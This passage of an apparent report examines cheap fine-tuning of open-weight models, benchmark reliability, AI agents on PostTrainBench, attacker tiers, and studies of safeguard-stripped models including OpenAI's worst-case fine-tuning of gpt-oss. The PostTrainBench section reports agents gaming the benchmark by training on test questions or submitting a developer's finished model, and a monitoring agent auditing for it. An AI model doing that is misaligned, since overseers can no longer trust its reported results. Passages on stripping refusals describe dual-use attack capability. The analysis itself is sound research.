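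| Open-RS3, 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | $42 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 46.7% | Filtering the problems with other models |
| Tina, 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning with LoRA | $9 | AIME 2024: 23.3% to 43.3% | $517 of other runs and tests |
| ReasonMaxxer, 2026 | Three model families | LoRA on the model's own answers | About $22 | Matches models trained with reinforcement learning | Search for settings, evaluation |

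Tina's $9 covers $8 of training and $1 of testing for the best version the team saved, at step 450 of one run. The team had to test all the saved versions to find the best one, and reproducing all of them from that run costs $31. All the experiments in the paper cost $526. That total is still cheap, and the team deserves credit for publishing a complete list of costs, which few projects do.

Neither Open-RS nor Tina kept improving with more training. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, the best results came within 50 to 100 steps. After 150 to 200 steps, scores fell and the model began to mix languages and write unreadable text. Wang, Asilis and colleagues found that their best versions had seen between 19% and 57% of the training data. They also found that dataset size hardly mattered, with an average over six tests of 48.5% for 1,390 problems and 49.3% for 93,700. They suggest that LoRA quickly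 teaches the model how to lay out its reasoning without changing its knowledge. As support, they note that the best version usually appeared just before the reward for correct layout became unstable, while accuracy rewards showed no such turning point.

### Does training create ability or bring it out?

If the Tina team is right about layout, the base model could already do the mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues give a similar explanation for s1: the base model had read large amounts of reasoning during its original training, and their 1,000 examples only activated it. Most of the research on this question concerns reinforcement learning, and much of it relies on a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers to a question is correct. If the model gets a question right with probability *p* each time, then:

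*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>*

A model that can solve a question 5% of the time will usually fail it in a single test and appear unable to solve it, but it has a 96% chance of answering correctly at least once in 64 attempts. If training only brings out existing ability, the base model should eventually solve the same questions as the trained one, whereas if training creates ability, some questions should stay out of the base model's reach however many attempts it gets.

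*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test used 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but that the model got right after reinforcement learning. Over 64 attempts at each problem, the base model was right 23.5% of the time on average and solved every problem at least once. Training had made the model reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. These problems are easy, and the result may not hold for harder ones.

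Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reported 90% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that changed fewer than 100 parameters. At 16 bits each, these hold less than 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text and too little to hold a course in mathematics. Supervised training with so few parameters barely improved on the base model. Another study, described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning without any training by starting the model's answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3.

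Part of the evidence that training adds new abilities comes from changes inside the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked a model's internal features during reinforcement learning. Features are patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of behaviour. Most features linked to reasoning already existed in the base model, and training only strengthened them. But 13 of them had no measurable link to reasoning in the first few saved versions and a clear one by the end. The paper takes this as direct evidence that training built them from scratch. However, a new feature doesn't by itself show that the model can solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

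*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model better at simple steps it can already do, and that the model can then chain them into solutions it would never have produced before. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. On this account, the two camps disagree partly about what to call a new ability, because the base model could already do each step but almost never solved the whole problem.

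The length of training also explains some of the disagreement. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that some researchers saw new strategies emerge when they trained for long enough and periodically reset the process. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* mostly supports the other side, but it also found gains from longer training. After scores seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy, ignoring layout mistakes, from 30.0% to 40.8%. Open-RS stopped at 50 to 100 steps and Tina's best version at 450. Steps differ in size between projects, so the comparison is rough, but the cheapest runs are clearly at the short end, where the evidence for new ability is weakest.

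Both sides accept that reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof of this. *rSIM* (2025) counted reasoning strategies, such as checking one's own work, in the answers of several Qwen models. The models with half a billion parameters used none and gained little from training. In one run, the reward climbed to about 0.3 and then collapsed to zero. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters used some of these strategies, and training made them do so more often.

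Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, may add new abilities. The same survey on reward modelling describes research in which training on a stronger teacher's answers raised pass@*k*, meaning the student solved problems it had previously failed in many attempts. In that research, reinforcement learning only made the model better at picking solutions it could already produce. The difference is plausible because a teacher's answers can contain steps the student would never have written. If so, s1 and Sky-T1 could have added more than Tina or Open-RS did, but showing this would require testing s1 with repeated sampling.

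Training that only makes a model more reliable matters most to users who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who can check answers automatically, for example by running a program against tests, could instead ask the original model 64 times and keep an answer that works.

### How far can the scores be trusted?

The size of these gains is hard to measure because most of the projects lead with AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. In the Tina experiments, a model with a rank-32 LoRA adapter scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 (14 correct answers), while one with a rank-64 adapter scored 20.0% (6 correct). The rank-64 model's average over all six tests was only 1.5 points lower, so the AIME difference was probably mostly chance, and AIME alone would have been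 misleading about the effect of rank.

Testing several versions and reporting the best makes this worse, because the top score is partly luck. For example, the Open-RS abstract reports a rise from 63% to 80% on AMC23, a competition test with 40 questions, and a score of 46.7% on AIME 2024, but these results come from two different models. Open-RS2 scored 80% on AMC23 but only 30.0% on AIME, and the 46.7% came from Open-RS3.

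The first of these results didn't hold up when Wang, Asilis and colleagues retested the published models under uniform conditions. Open-RS2 scored 62.5% on AMC23, the same as the base model, and averaged 41.6% over six tests, compared with 41.2% before training. Open-RS3 did better, with 43.3% on AIME and an average of 46.1%. The retest used a single answer per question, so it is noisy too, but on this evidence one of the two headline gains from the $42 budget may not exist.

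Even the starting model's score can be uncertain. NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview* gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 16.7% on AIME 2024, while the s1 paper gives the same model 26.7%, so Sky-T1's gain could be 27 points or only 17. DeepScaleR's developers reduced this problem by averaging over 16 answers to each question, which takes more compute but removes much of the random variation from sampling. Averaging can't make up for the test having only 30 questions.

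Contamination is harder to measure. It occurs when a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, so the model may remember the answers. AIME 2024 took place more than half a year before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, and MATH500 comes from a dataset published in 2021, so questions from both could have been in Qwen2.5's training data. The s1 team removed overlapping questions from its own 1,000 examples, but nobody outside Alibaba can do the same for the base model's training data. Training that helps a model recall memorised answers would look the same in these scores as training that helps it reason.

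Newer questions provide a partial check. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had published the base model used for Tina. The best Tina model gained 20 points (six questions) on the 2024 competition and still gained 10 points (three questions) on the 2025 one. With so few questions, the difference could be chance, but it's a reason to give more weight to the newer test.

Nearly all of these projects also depend on one family of models, Qwen. TinyZero, s1 and Sky-T1 started from Qwen models, and the other three runs of 2025 started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. *Learning from Less* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with little data and computing, used Qwen3-4B for all its experiments. Qwen may respond unusually well to such training. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a case in which reinforcement learning improved a model by activating habits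 it already had, such as reasoning in code, rather than by teaching it anything through the reward. A model without those habits would presumably gain less. ReasonMaxxer's results in three families offer some reassurance, and *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) includes a Llama model among the five it trained on a single A40 within 24 hours. However, there is still much less evidence for other families than for Qwen.

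### What others have already paid for

Tina's $9 run improved a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, starting from a Qwen model that Alibaba had paid to train. The distilled model could already solve about 83% of MATH500 before the run. Spending the same $9 on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model in *rSIM* would probably have produced almost no gain.

The teacher model also limits how much a student can improve. On AIME 2024, s1 scored up to 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for its Gemini teacher, and Sky-T1 scored 43.3%, compared with 50.0% for its teacher, QwQ. A student can occasionally overtake its teacher on a narrow task, but neither of these did. Training on more examples from a better teacher can raise scores further. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 800,000 examples from R1, at 72.6%. Anyone can download that model, so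 the cheapest way to get from 27% to 73% on AIME was to download it rather than train a new one.

The price of reaching a given level therefore drops abruptly whenever a developer releases a better model, far more than it does from any improvement in LoRA or GPU rents. The price of getting beyond the best released model does not fall in the same way, because developers now do the easy part of this training before release. For example, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) tried reinforcement learning, on a limited computing budget, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that Alibaba had already trained heavily for reasoning, and had difficulty improving on its original performance. The paper suggests that the model may have been too small and too thoroughly optimised to specialise without losing some of its general ability. Larger models would have fitted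 the budget in principle, but they took too long to generate answers.

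## How much expertise is still needed?

Researchers carried out nearly all of the cheap runs above. A beginner would have struggled to repeat them in 2023, even with the published data, because the training software required considerable technical knowledge. Newer tools automate most of that work, and an AI agent can now attempt a whole training job on a small model for roughly $50. Agents do best on narrow tasks with a reliable test, but overall the models they train remain well behind the versions that developers release. Neither the tools nor the agents can reliably judge whether a run has worked.

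### What the tools have taken over

Somebody repeating the Alpaca run in spring 2023 needed to know how to do five things, and software now helps with each of them.

| Task | What could go wrong | What handles it now |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a model among processors | The processors hold mismatched data, or one fails and stops the run | QLoRA, which often makes one processor enough, and hosted services |
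| Fitting the run into memory | One long text crashes it after hours of training | Checkpointing, small default batches and hosted services |
| Formatting the data | The model learns a layout that it never meets in use | Configuration tools with ready-made formats |
| Setting the learning rate | The model learns too little or forgets what it knew | Shared recipes and default settings |
| Evaluation | A higher score doesn't reflect a better model | Ready-made programs, but only for established tests |

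The first tools to reduce the expertise needed were libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL. They contain the training loop, the part of the program that feeds in examples and updates the weights, so beginners no longer have to write it themselves. Someone still has to pick a training method, and Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) counts more than 75 in the library.

Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory removed most of the code that users still had to write. The user fills in a text file with the name of the model, the dataset, the data format, the LoRA rank and the learning rate, and the program trains the model. People can share these files, so a beginner can start from settings that worked for somebody else. No-code programs such as Unsloth Studio replace the file with menus and buttons. Even training across several machines has become easier. The 2026 version of Forgather, a small open-source tool, lets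 users start such a run from a web page. With the previous version, they had to copy the dataset to every machine by hand or wait while each one downloaded and indexed it.

Hosted services such as Tinker also manage the hardware, so customers avoid most memory errors, but they still have to supply the data and a short program.

These tools simplify a single training run, but the full process by which a leading developer turns a base model into a product has become harder. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk by a researcher who worked on the open Tülu and Olmo models, describes the change. In 2022 the standard recipe had three stages. By 2026 developers were training separate specialist models for different fields and then distilling them into one. Reinforcement learning had grown too. In one Microsoft production run that Lambert cites, the median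 attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. He compares post-training now to pretraining in early 2023, when few groups could afford it. Easier tools have therefore helped people who want to improve one of a model's skills far more than people who want to match a leading laboratory.

### PostTrainBench: an agent does the whole job

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that runs its commands and returns the results. It can write training code, start a run, read any error messages and try again. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can train other models without help.

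Each agent gets a base model, a test on which to raise the model's score, and 10 hours on one H100 with internet access. It gets no training code, data or settings, and nobody answers its questions. Standard software is already installed, along with a script the agent can run at any time to score the model on the test.

The four base models are Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. Each is the raw version, before its developer trained it to follow instructions. Each agent has 28 jobs, one for each combination of the four models and seven tests. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times on every job and the others once.

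The overall score is a weighted average. Each test's weight is proportional to:

*1 / (score of the developer's own instruction-tuned version − score of the base model)*

The untrained models average 7.5% and the developers' own versions 51.1%. Closing the whole gap between them on any one test adds about 6.2 points to the average. A point on AIME 2025, where the gap is about 27 points, therefore counts about three times as much as a point on the function-calling test BFCL, where the gap is about 83.

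One published run shows what an agent has to deal with. Claude Opus 4.5 was trying to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a coding test. The base model had failed all of the first 20 problems. The agent searched the web for a dataset, wrote a LoRA training program, and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. With four hours left, the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and completed a training run. The scoring script then failed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file. The model scored 28.7%, and another training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes.

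The agent handled the memory, the data format and the missing file, any of which might have stopped a beginner. But it lost more than half its time to a run that an experienced person would have known was too long, because a short trial would have shown the training speed.

The language model cost $4.62 to use in that example. Rank and colleagues put the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 at $600 to $750 "per run", which probably covers all 28 jobs, or about $21 to $27 each. Several weaker agents cost less than $35 for the same amount of work, or just over a dollar per job. Rank and colleagues estimate that the H100 costs up to another $30 per job, so at these prices the agent costs no more than the processor it uses.

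### How much of the score is real improvement?

The table gives the average over the four base models. For the "with examples" column, Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt and did not train the base models further. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later study that uses the same benchmark.

| Test | Base models | With examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Developers' versions |
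|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| GPQA, doctoral-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval, coding | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
| BFCL, function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
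| HealthBench, health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the March 2026 paper, tripled the base models' average score, but most of that rise came from teaching them to format their answers properly. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA. The base models scored 8.5%, which means they often gave no valid answer, and after training they scored 25.5%, which is no better than guessing. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised the average across all tests to 18.1% without any training. Training by Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than prompting only on BFCL, where a model has to write a command for another program in exactly the right form, and its average is no longer ahead if BFCL is left out.

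GPT-5.6 Sol's results are better evidence of skill. Its models beat the prompted base models on every test and scored about twice as high in coding, but they remained far behind the developers' versions on AIME.

Agents have sometimes beaten a model's developers on a single test. On BFCL, which tests function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version, and an agent-trained SmolLM3-3B reached 91%, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's version. Google and Hugging Face were building general assistants, whereas the agents could give up other abilities to improve function calling. Rank and colleagues also count a GPQA score of 33% as a win over Google's 31%, but a two-point difference on 448 questions could easily be chance.

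Somebody who just wants a good small model can download the developers' versions for free, and these are better on average than anything the agents produced. Training with an agent makes sense when the user needs a skill that the developers' versions lack.

### Cheating, and the checks for it

The rules forbid agents from training on the test questions, changing the scoring script or starting from any model other than the one supplied. Another agent, based on GPT-5.1 Codex, reads the code from each run and looks for test data and forbidden models. If it finds a violation, the run gets the base model's score.

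Rank and colleagues report 23 cases of contamination across five agents in one part of the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs. In one case, it copied HumanEval problems into its training data and changed only the function names. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times. After several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version instead.

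Some violations look more like mistakes that a person could also make. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on a section of the BFCL dataset that is labelled "train" but contains the test questions. The 89% result above came from the same agent and test. That run presumably passed the check for violations, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss violations. Claude Opus 4.6 also used a public coding dataset that included problems derived from HumanEval.

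Cheating is a bigger problem for a beginner than for the benchmark's organisers, who use a second agent to audit the code. A beginner would probably see only a high score and believe it.

### How fast the agents are improving

Published scores for the same agent differ, so progress is easy to misread. The March paper and the ICLR conference version of *PostTrainBench* give the best agent's score as 23.2%. The ICML conference version gives 27.9%, most likely because it includes newer agents, though its summary doesn't name the best one. The PostTrainBench website's changelog lists Claude Opus 4.7 as taking first place in late April 2026. The organisers also added runs in which they told an agent to continue whenever it stopped early, and in March they repeated runs by five agents because some had edited the template that formats conversations.

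GPT-5.4 alone has at least three scores: 20.2% in the March paper, 19.0% in *TrainExplorer* and 23.2% in a study that ran it on a different processor. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a single table, and the comparison here uses the one in *TrainExplorer*, published in November 2026. Many of its scores for older agents match the March paper's to the decimal, so its figures for those agents probably come from the public leaderboard.

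| Agent | Open-weight? | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 28.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 31.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 36.2% |

GPT-5.4 closed about a quarter of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed about two-thirds. Some of these gains were easy to make. Rank and colleagues predicted that agents would reach about 30% fairly quickly by fixing formats and instruction-following, and that getting close to 50% would probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. The table leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so it may understate what agents could do by the end of the year.

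The open-weight agents score only a few points below the best closed one. Users can run them on rented processors, where no provider can withdraw the agent or see what it is training.

### Putting an expert's habits into software

Agents improve further when someone gives them a procedure to follow. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that even strong agents used the wrong conversation template or made mistakes when packing (joining short examples to fill a fixed length). The researchers turned experienced people's working practices into instructions and scripts. The agent has to inspect the test's format before preparing data, and it can train only with LLaMA-Factory. It has to complete a small training run before a full one. After each round, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers, classifies the errors and records what it tried.

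With this package, GPT-5.4's average rose from 23.2% to 26.9%, and that of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Yu and colleagues also tested the package with parts removed, using Qwen3-4B as the model to train. The complete package scored 32.6%. Without the evaluation instructions, it scored 24.0%, and commands to test a model failed three times as often. Without the training instructions, it scored 20.2%, below the 26.7% GPT-5.4 scored with no package, so an incomplete package can evidently be worse than none.

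*TrainExplorer* addresses two other problems. Agents tend to stay with the first approach they try, and they change several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped. In the March paper, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only Claude models tried the reinforcement learning method behind R1. *TrainExplorer* gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from and lets it change only one part of the process per experiment. With this system, the open-weight GLM-5.2 averaged 39.0%, up from 31.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary agent program. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol running without *TrainExplorer*. In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the library and 34.2% without the single-change rule.

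Results for GLM-4.7, an older model, show how much the surrounding software can matter. In the March paper, it did no better than the untrained base models. *TrainExplorer* lists it 26 points higher, at 33.4%, with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent generate training data. The two results come from different set-ups, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

Developers can publish such packages for free, as Yu and colleagues did, so one expert's work can help any number of beginners. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead generates practice jobs meant to train these skills into the agent's own model. However, most of these systems' reported gains come from the same seven tests and may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

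### What PostTrainBench leaves out

The benchmark covers only models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which are small enough to fully fine-tune on one H100. A trillion-parameter model would require a server or a hosted service, so mistakes like the six-hour run above would cost more.

All seven tests are well known, and people have published training data, recipes and discussions for most of them. The agent can find this material online, and its own training data may have included it. An industrial company that wants a model to interpret its maintenance records has no such material.

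The supplied scoring script may be the biggest help. The agent can use it after each attempt to check whether the model has improved, and it appears to contain the same questions as the final evaluation. The agent can therefore keep whichever version scores highest on those questions, which inflates the result. Outside the benchmark, the user has to write a test before the agent can check its progress this way.

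The starting point is also unusually favourable, because a raw base model can improve a lot with simple instruction training. Most people would instead start from the developer's finished version, which is harder to improve, as the quantum field theory project found.

### The judgement that remains

Choosing data requires some knowledge of the subject and the model. In the s1 experiments, training on carefully chosen questions led to a higher AIME score than training on random ones. Software can remove duplicates and broken text, but it can't easily detect that a dataset covers the wrong skill or contains plausible errors, and it may miss test questions under a misleading label.

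Failed runs are hard to notice because many produce no error message. If the training data uses one conversation template and the finished program uses another, training finishes normally but the model answers badly. The broken error signal that Soup's developer checked for is just as easy to miss. An experienced person reads some of the model's answers early and checks that the model can learn a tiny dataset almost perfectly. If it can't, something in the program is probably broken.

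Most attempts don't improve the model, even when nothing breaks. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-4B, the complete system ran 111 rounds of training and testing and kept an improvement from only seven. A beginner who stops after one or two tries might conclude that the task is impossible. With enough tries, though, a beginner will eventually get a high score by luck.

That makes it important to distinguish a real gain from one produced by the way the test was run. Comparing the trained model with a prompted base model, as described above, is a good check and costs almost nothing. If a few examples in the prompt produce the same score, the training has mainly taught a format. A trainer can also set aside new questions until the end, test both models on them under identical conditions, and ask each question several times. For a specialised subject, somebody still has to know what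 a correct answer looks like. An agent can write test questions and mark the answers, but a user who doesn't know the subject cannot check its marking.

### Testing beginners directly

PostTrainBench, *AutoTrainess* and *TrainExplorer* all measure agents working alone, so they don't show how much an agent helps a beginner. A beginner might save a run by noticing that the model's answers make no sense, or ruin it by asking the agent for the wrong thing.

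A randomised trial could measure how much expertise is still needed. The organisers would recruit people who can use a computer but have never trained a model, and ask each of them to improve a finished open-weight model at a particular skill, with 10 hours on an H100. One group would have only web searches and written guides, another a no-code program, and a third an AI agent. The same agent would also attempt the task alone, and a few experienced engineers would provide an upper reference point.

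The task should come with no scoring script. The organisers would keep unpublished questions for the final test and count a run as successful if the trained model clearly beat the original model when the original had examples in its prompt. Before seeing the result, each participant would say whether they thought the model had improved. Comparing their answers with the results would show whether tools that help people train a model also help them recognise a bad one.

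If 20% of people succeeded with guides and 50% with an agent, the trial would need about 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Paying 120 participants $21 an hour for 10 hours would cost $25,200, and their processors would cost about $3,600 at $3 an hour. The agent might add $1,000.

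## Which attackers can afford which changes, and what have they done so far?

A beginner who can't train a model can download one that somebody else has trained. An attacker's own money and skill therefore matter much less for changes that people have already published than you would expect from the price of a training run. They still matter a great deal for new changes, such as adding a skill that no public dataset covers.

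### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five levels by their ability to steal a model its developer keeps secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of these levels and applies them to the theft of training methods. RAND left out published models because guarding one copy of a file is pointless once anyone can download it.

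RAND's budgets and team sizes are still a useful guide to what attackers can spend. But an attacker who already has the weights needs skill in training models rather than hacking, and also needs data, which RAND's definitions don't cover. The last two columns of the table add estimates of training skill and data.

| Level | RAND's budget | RAND's people and time | Skill in training models | Data within reach |
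|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Up to $1,000 | One person, several days | Can follow a guide or instruct an AI agent | Public datasets and answers from open-weight teachers |
| Skilled individual | Up to $10,000 | One person, several weeks | Has trained models before and can find faults in a run | The same, plus a small set of their own examples |
| Criminal group | Up to $1 million | Ten people, several months | Usually has to recruit it | The same, plus stolen files and closed models' answers obtained through fraudulent accounts |
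| Well-funded organisation | Up to $10 million | 100 people, a year | Employs a specialist team | Examples and practice environments made by paid experts |
| State | Up to $1 billion | 1,000 people, several years | Runs or directs whole laboratories | Secret research and government records |

Skill at stealing model weights and skill at training models don't always go together. RAND assumes that each level of attacker can do everything the level below can, but ten professional hackers may know less about training than one machine-learning student. RAND's fourth level includes many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies, but an ordinary company could spend $10 million on training. RAND also puts disgruntled employees in the third level because they can reach secret weights from the inside, but nobody needs inside help to get published weights.

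The next table gives estimates of what each attacker could do to a published model, based on current prices and how well AI agents and beginners' tools work.

| Attacker | Download another's fine-tune | Remove safeguards | Specialise a model | Run long reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Yes | Yes, with published software | Sometimes, on a common task with a ready-made test | No |
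| Skilled individual | Yes | Yes | Yes, if public data or an open-weight teacher covers the skill | Only on small models |
| Criminal group | Yes | Yes | Yes, including on stolen data | Could pay for it, but may lack the people |
| Well-funded organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, including on experts' examples | Yes |
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes, including on secret data | Yes, and could train its own base model |

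Even attackers with little money can afford some of these changes. Supervised training of Qwen3-8B costs $22, so a novice with $1,000 could afford 45 attempts. A skilled individual could pay the $4,500 that DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning cost. Expert data would be harder to get. A thousand examples that each take an hour to write cost at least $21,000, twice the skilled individual's budget, and many experts would refuse to write them for a criminal at any price. Long reinforcement learning on a large model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, going by DeepSeek's $294,000 for R1, and requires people who can keep the run stable.

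### One person pays and everyone else copies

RAND points out that an attack is more likely to succeed at least once when many people try it, even if each will probably fail. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of producing a good modified model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99%. With published weights, one success can be enough, because that person can post the modified model for others to download.

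People who download an improved model don't need to understand how it works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training method has little value for someone without the computing, data and engineers to use it. Using a finished model requires only a machine that can run it. This matters most to novices, who would otherwise have to choose data, get a training run to work and judge the result. A state gains much less from downloading one, since it could have made most of these changes itself.

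The extent of this copying is clearest for models whose safeguards someone has removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counts 3,471 such original models and 8,164 repackaged copies uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 to Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can share models. The repackaged copies are compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers. There were 2.4 copies per original on average, but other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two.

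At least 1,055 accounts published original models of this kind, and 61% of them published only one. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. 10a Labs says other accounts' copies of those models are still in circulation, but doesn't say how many.

Making an original has also become easier. In late 2025 a developer released software that removes a model's safeguards with a single command. New originals rose from about 89 per month before the release to about 338 per month afterwards, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

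Use of the models had started to grow before that software existed. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications built on models without safeguards. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, with growth accelerating from mid-2025. 10a Labs links the increase to a service that lets a user download and start a model with one command. The timing suggests that easy downloading did more to spread these models than a larger choice of them did, though it doesn't prove the connection.

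These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify the models and nobody checked its decisions by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, used a different method and found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. One user can download many models, or the same model many times, so this total doesn't measure how many people downloaded them. The ten most popular models had more than 2.5 million downloads each. Hugging Face had labelled only 16.5% of the models as unsuitable for some audiences.

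Copying a model is free, but the most capable ones are still expensive to run. About 41% of the models 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card or a good laptop. Running a copied version of Kimi K2.6 takes a server that costs $18.80 an hour. The copies also don't always do what the user wants. Sokhansanj (2025), whose survey 10a Labs cites, found that "uncensored" models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

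### OpenAI as the rich attacker

In August 2025, around the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI published a study in which it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could afford a lot of further training. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek reported for R1. That budget puts the attacker among the well-funded organisations in the tables above. Few of them would have training software as good as the study's, which OpenAI also uses for its own reasoning models.

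Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing. It then refused almost none of the unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology and cybersecurity and compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

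In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, although Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that skill.

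Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. On one set of questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who scored 20%.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions that require finding a weakness in a practice system. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. In larger simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing its safeguards couldn't raise its score either.

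The model's success rate rose slowly with more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching a private copy of some software for weaknesses, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model didn't reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, so OpenAI considered the release unlikely to advance what open models could do. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was assessing its own product, but its test was much more demanding than the usual check of whether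 the released version refuses harmful requests.

Attackers might gain more than these results show if they used other models or were better prepared. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, which left less for an attacker to gain. Wallace and colleagues describe their specialist data as small and incomplete. They also didn't fine-tune the DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba models they used for comparison, so it's unknown how much the same budget would have improved those models.

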